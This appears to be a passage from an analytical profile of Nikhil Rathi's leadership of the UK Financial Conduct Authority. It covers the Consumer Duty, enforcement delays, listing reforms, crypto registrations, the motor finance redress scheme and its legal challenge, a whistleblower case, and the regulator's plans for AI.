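It is more likely that he adapted to a decision that was not his to make. In 2025 he justified his position to MPs by saying that the government had set a clear direction and that the FCA should "align with that". He did not say that his earlier objections had been wrong. Hillier sensed that he still had concerns and invited him to speak truth to power. Rathi called this "a very tempting invitation" but did not take it up. The change was also smaller than the two quotations suggest. In 2020 nobody had asked him specifically about a secondary objective, which ranks below consumer protection and so gives firms weaker grounds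 for challenging the FCA. Throughout, he held that high standards make a financial centre competitive.

### Risk, failure and ambition

Encouraging growth means allowing more risk, and Rathi has argued since before he took office that Parliament must accept the consequences. In written answers in 2020, he told MPs that the FCA would "never operate a zero-failure regime". He argued that preventing every failure was impossible and that trying would harm competition, because some firms fail in a working market. Investments also carry risk, and the economy needs people to take some of it.

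By 2025 he had examples. After the FCA relaxed its rules for listed companies, 23 mergers and acquisitions went ahead without the shareholder votes the old rules would have required. He had warned before the change that one or two things would go wrong as a result. He also expected some new technology to disappoint, such as a chatbot the FCA had allowed a firm to try. A disappointing result would not necessarily mean the FCA had been wrong to allow the trial, because the possible benefits might have justified it.

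His most difficult example was financial advice. Many people cannot or will not pay for personal advice, and the FCA was planning "targeted support", which would be cheaper and less tailored to the individual. Most of them would be better off with it than with nothing, but some customers who would have received personal advice under the existing system might get targeted support instead and do worse. Rathi wanted to know how MPs would weigh a benefit across the whole system against losses to a few of their constituents.

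Baldwin asked Rathi whether the root of the FCA's risk aversion was "your risk aversion", because he was thinking of his next job. She called him one of the outstanding public servants of his generation, with perhaps 20 years of his career ahead of him, and said it was well known that he had applied to be Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. She said a scandal at the FCA would be the worst thing for such a career.

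Rathi answered that he was thinking about the job he had and the FCA's legal objectives, and cited the listing reforms as a risk he had taken openly. He did not dispute that he had applied for the other post. The reforms support his answer, because a regulator concerned only with avoiding blame would have left the old rules alone. But warning MPs in advance that things will go wrong also protects the person giving the warning, so his openness fits Baldwin's theory as well as his own account.

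Rathi accepted that MPs should "hold our feet to the fire if we fail operationally", and asked only for a fuller discussion of the choices behind other failures. The two are difficult to tell apart, because when customers lose money, the FCA may have knowingly accepted that risk, or its supervisors may have missed a warning, or both. Neither Rathi nor the committee proposed a test for deciding which. Hillier had already told him that MPs would bring him every difficult case in which someone had lost out.

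## Work at the FCA since October 2020: rules, cases and outside criticism

In a July 2021 speech on the FCA's business plan, Rathi (2021) promised that the regulator would be more innovative, assertive and adaptive. He also said it would be clearer about which outcomes mattered and how it measured them. MPs had asked him about this in 2020, but he had put off answering.

Rathi answers for everything the FCA does but decides only part of it. Parliament sets its objectives and powers, the courts interpret the law, and only the FCA's board, of which he is a member, can make rules. He has more direct control over how the organisation works, how fast it moves and what it says in public. In *Nikhil Rathi’s FCA is ready to go on the offensive*, an interview for City A.M., Lyon judged that difficult situations dominated Rathi's first term, "most beyond his control, some firmly in it".

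### The Consumer Duty

Rathi told MPs in 2020 that he wanted to revive work on a stronger duty towards consumers. The Financial Services Act 2021 then required the FCA to consult on a duty of care and make rules before August 2022, and its board made them in July 2022. These rules, known as the Consumer Duty, took effect on 31 July 2023 for products on sale, and a year later for products that firms had stopped selling but customers still held.

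Earlier rules told firms to treat customers fairly, and a firm could often comply by disclosing the right information. The Duty makes the firm responsible for the result as well. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing harm they could have foreseen, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four parts of the relationship:

| Area | What the firm must do |
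|---|---|
| Products and services | Design each product for a defined group of customers and aim sales at that group |
| Price and value | Charge a price that is reasonable for the benefits customers get |
| Consumer understanding | Give customers information they can understand, in time for them to use it |
| Consumer support | Avoid making it harder to complain, switch or cancel than it was to buy |

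Firms must also monitor how their customers fare, and their boards must review the results at least once a year.

The Duty's clearest effect was on guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which covers the gap between a motor insurer's payout for a written-off car and what the driver paid or still owes for it. The FCA found that customers got back only 6% of premiums in claims, while some firms paid up to 70% to sellers as commission. In February 2024 insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling the product until they could show it was fair value. But this was one small market, and insurers had been under a similar fair-value rule since 2021, so the change cannot be attributed to the Duty alone. The Duty's effect on consumers generally is much harder to measure, because interest rates and prices rose sharply in the same period.

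In a speech at Mansion House in October 2022, *The role of the FCA in a changing regulatory landscape*, Rathi (2022) told firms that their early effort on the Consumer Duty should mean fewer new rules later. The FCA has since simplified some requirements. In February 2025, for example, it stopped expecting each board to appoint a Consumer Duty champion. But it has also written new rules for targeted support and for "buy now, pay later" credit, the second because ministers extended its remit. That is more new rulemaking than the speech might have led firms to expect.

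Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty, because the FCA decided against giving them that right. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court. In March 2026 the FCA and the Treasury disagreed over whether Duty cases could fall outside the ombudsman's scope, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that publishes committee evidence. The FCA opposed any exclusion, with good reason, because without the ombudsman it would have to do almost all the work of enforcing the Duty itself.

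### Enforcement and the plan to name firms

MPs complained in 2020 that the FCA took too long over its cases, and the delays continued for several years. Cases it closed in 2023/24 had taken 42 months on average. The FCA gave that figure in October 2024 when it announced a £29 million fine on Starling Bank for weak controls against financial crime, a case it had finished in 14 months.

Starling showed that the FCA could work faster, but a regulator naturally publicises its quick cases. According to GRIP's *FCA promises faster enforcement and greater rewards for cooperation* (2025), Therese Chambers, one of the FCA's two heads of enforcement, described in October 2025 a deliberate move from many slow investigations to fewer, faster ones. This makes the average length of investigations harder to interpret. It can fall because investigators work better, or because the FCA takes on simpler cases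 and leaves more misconduct uninvestigated.

Rathi had also told MPs in 2020 that too many decisions went up to committees. In November 2021 the FCA gave its own staff several powers that had belonged to its Regulatory Decisions Committee, a panel separate from the investigators. Staff could now refuse a firm's application or restrict its business without going to the panel. Industry lawyers correctly objected that firms were losing an independent check.

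Some delays are outside the FCA's control. Rathi told the Treasury Committee in June 2025 that the FCA had sometimes been unable to reach witnesses abroad or extradite suspects, and had dropped cases it could no longer usefully pursue. Many foreign securities regulators have no criminal powers, so the FCA has to work with other agencies in those countries. He was willing to tell MPs about cases that became public in court, but wanted to consult the government before criticising a particular country.

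The plan to name firms under investigation was the FCA's most visible attempt to be assertive, and it failed. The regulator names such firms only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to name them whenever doing so was in the public interest, and to give them no more than a day's notice. It argued that publicity would deter misconduct, encourage witnesses to come forward and show the public that it was acting.

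Firms replied that an announcement could damage their share price and drive away customers before anyone had proved wrongdoing, and that many investigations end without a finding against the firm. The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, publicly urged the FCA to reconsider. In November 2024 the FCA offered ten business days' notice and said it would consider the harm to the firm, but a House of Lords committee still strongly criticised the proposal and the FCA's handling of it.

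The FCA dropped the public interest test in March 2025, saying there was no consensus for it. It kept some less contentious changes, such as confirming an investigation that someone else had already made public. The FCA had designed the policy and misjudged the reaction, and it gave way a month before the Chancellor reappointed Rathi. No court or vote in Parliament forced it to drop the test, so the FCA's leadership is more clearly responsible for this failure than for most of the others.

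### Listing rules and growth

The listing reforms began with a review that the Treasury commissioned from Lord Hill, a former European commissioner. He reported in March 2021 that London's rules were discouraging companies from listing there. The FCA then made large changes in the direction he recommended. Its new rules took effect on 29 July 2024 and merged the old premium and standard categories into a single category for most commercial companies.

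Under the old rules, a premium-listed company needed its shareholders' approval for deals generally worth at least a quarter of its own size, and for large transactions with insiders, such as a major shareholder. For most of these deals, the company now only has to publish information. Shareholders still vote on reverse takeovers, in which a company buys a business at least as large as itself, and on leaving the exchange. Founders gained more freedom to keep shares with extra votes, and companies no longer need a three-year revenue record to list.

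Many large investors opposed the changes. The International Corporate Governance Network, which represents institutional investors, was among those who argued that the vote protected shareholders from directors who overpay for acquisitions. The vote also gave directors a reason to consult shareholders before agreeing a deal. Investors who disapprove can still sell their shares or vote against the directors later, but by then the company has spent the money. Index funds have even less choice because they must normally hold every company in the index.

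Rathi conceded to the Treasury Committee in June 2025 that not all investors had welcomed the change, but said it had made British companies "somewhat more competitive". The 23 deals he cited show that companies used the new freedom to proceed without a shareholder vote, but not how many of the deals shareholders would have blocked or how many would never have happened under the old rules. The case for the reform depends on the second number. The reform had not yet revived the market for new listings either, since Bloomberg was still writing of an "IPO drought" in London in June.

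Rathi has been fairly candid about how little he can prove about the FCA's effect on growth. Uhlig's *FCA CEO* reports that at the City dinner in October 2024 he accepted that "the jury is out on whether the FCA is helping to achieve growth". UK Parliament's transcript of a committee hearing he attended in July 2025 records a member's complaint that the FCA's new five-year strategy "lacks a delivery roadmap". He had promised clearer measures of success four years earlier.

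### Crypto firms

The FCA was much less accommodating to crypto firms. Since January 2020, they have had to register with it under anti-money-laundering law. The FCA judges each application against regulations that ministers wrote, checking, among other things, whether the firm knows who its customers are and can spot suspicious payments.

Rathi told the Treasury Committee that some of the sharpest criticism of the FCA came from this industry. He denied that "refusing, or not approving, 85% of the applications" was hostile to innovation, and said the firms had not met the legal standards. The 85% includes many applicants who withdrew before the FCA reached a decision. He added that the FCA had shown firms how to reach the standard and that the approval rate had since improved significantly.

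He also said that the FCA had kept out firms that later "failed catastrophically" in other countries. They would be his best evidence, but he did not name them. He reminded MPs that prime ministers had sometimes been very keen on particular sectors, and Sunak, who first appointed him, had wanted to make Britain a centre for crypto. So the registrations are a rare case in which Rathi can point to years of resisting what ministers and an industry wanted. In July 2026 his deputy, Sarah Pritchard, described a much wider set of crypto rules to MPs, covering firms' capital, their resilience and customers' access to the ombudsman, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

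### Motor finance

The largest consumer case of Rathi's time at the FCA began with a type of car loan commission that the regulator had decided to ban before he arrived. Many British drivers buy cars with loans that the dealer arranges, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Some lenders let the dealer choose the interest rate within a range and paid more commission for a higher rate. The dealer therefore gained by making the loan more expensive, usually without the customer knowing. The ban took effect in January 2021, and the FCA estimated that it would save customers £165 million a year.

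The ban did not help earlier borrowers. In January 2024, after the ombudsman had upheld complaints about these commissions, the FCA opened a review of past lending and paused the deadline for firms to answer complaints. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal took a very broad view of dealers' duties to customers, under which lenders might have owed compensation for almost any commission the borrower had not knowingly agreed to. In August 2025 the Supreme Court rejected most of that reasoning but upheld the claim of one borrower, Marcus Johnson. It held that his relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act because the commission equalled 55% of the total charge for credit and nobody had properly told him about it or about the dealer's ties to the lender.

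That left millions of loans that resembled Johnson's to differing degrees. The FCA could have left borrowers to complain or sue one at a time. It chose instead to use its power to order a redress scheme, under which lenders compensate a whole class of customers. Its proposal of October 2025 worked like this:

1. The lender identifies loans made between April 2007 and November 2024 on which it paid commission.
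2. It checks whether the dealer could adjust the interest rate, whether the commission was very high, and whether the dealer had an exclusive or preferential tie to the lender.
3. If the lender did not properly disclose such an arrangement, it generally has to treat the relationship as unfair.
4. Most of these borrowers receive the average of two sums, the commission and an estimate of what they overpaid, with interest added. Borrowers whose cases closely match Johnson's get the whole commission back.

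If the commission was £500 and the estimated overpayment £900, for example, the borrower would get £700 plus interest. Averaging avoids a detailed inquiry into each loan, but some people will get less than they might have won in court. Lenders said the proposal was too generous.

The scheme that followed is worth £9.1 billion, according to International Adviser, a financial news site. The group Consumer Voice has brought a legal challenge, arguing that the scheme short-changes consumers to save lenders from large bills. In June 2025, Rathi had told MPs that 50 of the 90 firms and trade bodies the FCA invited to an early meeting about a possible scheme came, as did six of the ten consumer groups invited. The industry was better represented, but this does not prove bias, because there are far more lenders than consumer groups.

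Rathi spoke to Consumer Voice's directors on a video call in April 2026, hours before the deadline for legal challenges. In court documents that the Guardian saw and International Adviser reported, the group alleges that he told them the FCA would be "unable to collaborate" with it if it sued. It says he also implied that hostile press briefings would follow, and that he called the challenge the "biggest risk to the scheme". The documents describe this as "an inappropriate intervention by a public official".

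The FCA replied that it did not recognise this description of the conversation. It said officials had spoken to lenders, claims firms and others before the deadline and had explained what a challenge would mean for consumers. It had also said it would defend the scheme robustly and be "upfront with consumers" about the reasons for any delay.

In both accounts, despite the denial, the FCA warned the group that a challenge would delay payments and that the public would hear why. They differ on whether Rathi also threatened to stop working with the group. That would be much more serious, because a regulator should not make its cooperation depend on people giving up their legal rights. The allegation comes from one side of a lawsuit, and no recording or independent account of the call has been published. Even on the FCA's version, Rathi was unwise to deliver the warning himself, so late and to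 a likely opponent.

The FCA also asked for Consumer Voice's claim to be rejected, alleging that the founders had not been open about their funding or their relationship with the law firm Courmacs Legal, and that both organisations operate for profit. Consumer Voice said that it works with law firms to help people recover money they are owed. The challenge was still unresolved at the start of September 2026. By law, such cases go to the Upper Tribunal, which considers whether a scheme is lawful rather than whether it is generous enough. Rathi had allegedly warned Consumer Voice that its challenge would prevent millions of people from being paid by Christmas.

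### The whistleblower case

The FCA depends on people inside firms to report misconduct. In autumn 2026, Rathi faced some of the harshest criticism of his tenure over the FCA's treatment of one such whistleblower, Simon Andriesz, a former managing director at the brokerage BGC Group. Andriesz died by suicide in September. He had reportedly told the FBI in 2020 and 2021 that BGC's then chief executive, Howard Lutnick, had undeclared business ties with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lutnick, who later became US commerce secretary, has denied any personal or professional relationship with Epstein.

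Andriesz had accused the British and American authorities of failing to hold BGC to account or protect him from retaliation, according to *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss* (Norman, 2026). The FCA had already apologised to him for giving misleading information about how he could qualify for whistleblower protection, and it opened an investigation after his death. Criticism of its handling of whistleblowers dominated its annual public meeting, according to the headline of Investment Week's *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism* (2026).

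Rathi told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that it was "important for us to reflect on how we communicated" with Andriesz. He called whistleblowing some of the FCA's most sensitive work and said it involved difficult decisions. Nothing published so far shows that he handled the case himself, and he could not say much while an investigation was under way. But his emphasis on communication was too narrow, because the FCA had given a whistleblower wrong information about his own legal protection, which is a failure of substance. In November 2024 an all-party group of MPs and peers had already called the regulator's treatment of whistleblowers "alarming".

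### Technology and artificial intelligence

Since taking over, Rathi has wanted the FCA to be as much a regulator of data and technology as of finance, and much of that ambition now concerns AI. In its "supercharged" sandbox, the FCA and partners such as Nvidia provide firms with data and computing power to build and test AI systems. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi said that Google would soon join. His main argument was that "legislation will never keep up" with the technology. He said some areas would still need detailed rules, but elsewhere the FCA would have to act before Parliament did and use its competition powers routinely. His example was "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come under the FCA's regulation, though the FCA had intervened earlier. Acting early can prevent harm, but it leaves firms less certain of what the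 regulator may require. The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, has since made seven recommendations, and the FCA's board has to decide which to adopt. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* describes growing recognition that some targeted rules for AI may be necessary.

The FCA is also considering how to use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, in its own work. In June Rathi described them as a possible "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where the FCA collects a billion rows of data a day. At the City dinner on 22 October he said that new technologies were putting threats to markets "on steroids" (Lyon, *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*, 2026). His draft speech proposed that agents review cases, combine firms' returns and intelligence, and point out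 gaps to staff. Human specialists would keep the difficult judgements, such as whether an AI system had manipulated a market (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). The draft gave no timetable. This division of labour is sensible but hard to maintain, because an agent that selects what staff see already shapes their judgement, and specialists may never learn of a warning it misses.

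In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms that want to use AI agents in financial products. It is also addressed to technology providers and social media platforms, many of which the FCA does not authorise. In June Rathi had told technology companies to do more to stop criminals using their platforms, noting that two-thirds of fraud cases in which victims authorised the payment themselves came through social media and messaging services. On 30 November, a week after the guidance, he gave a speech on customers' financial capability in a digital age.
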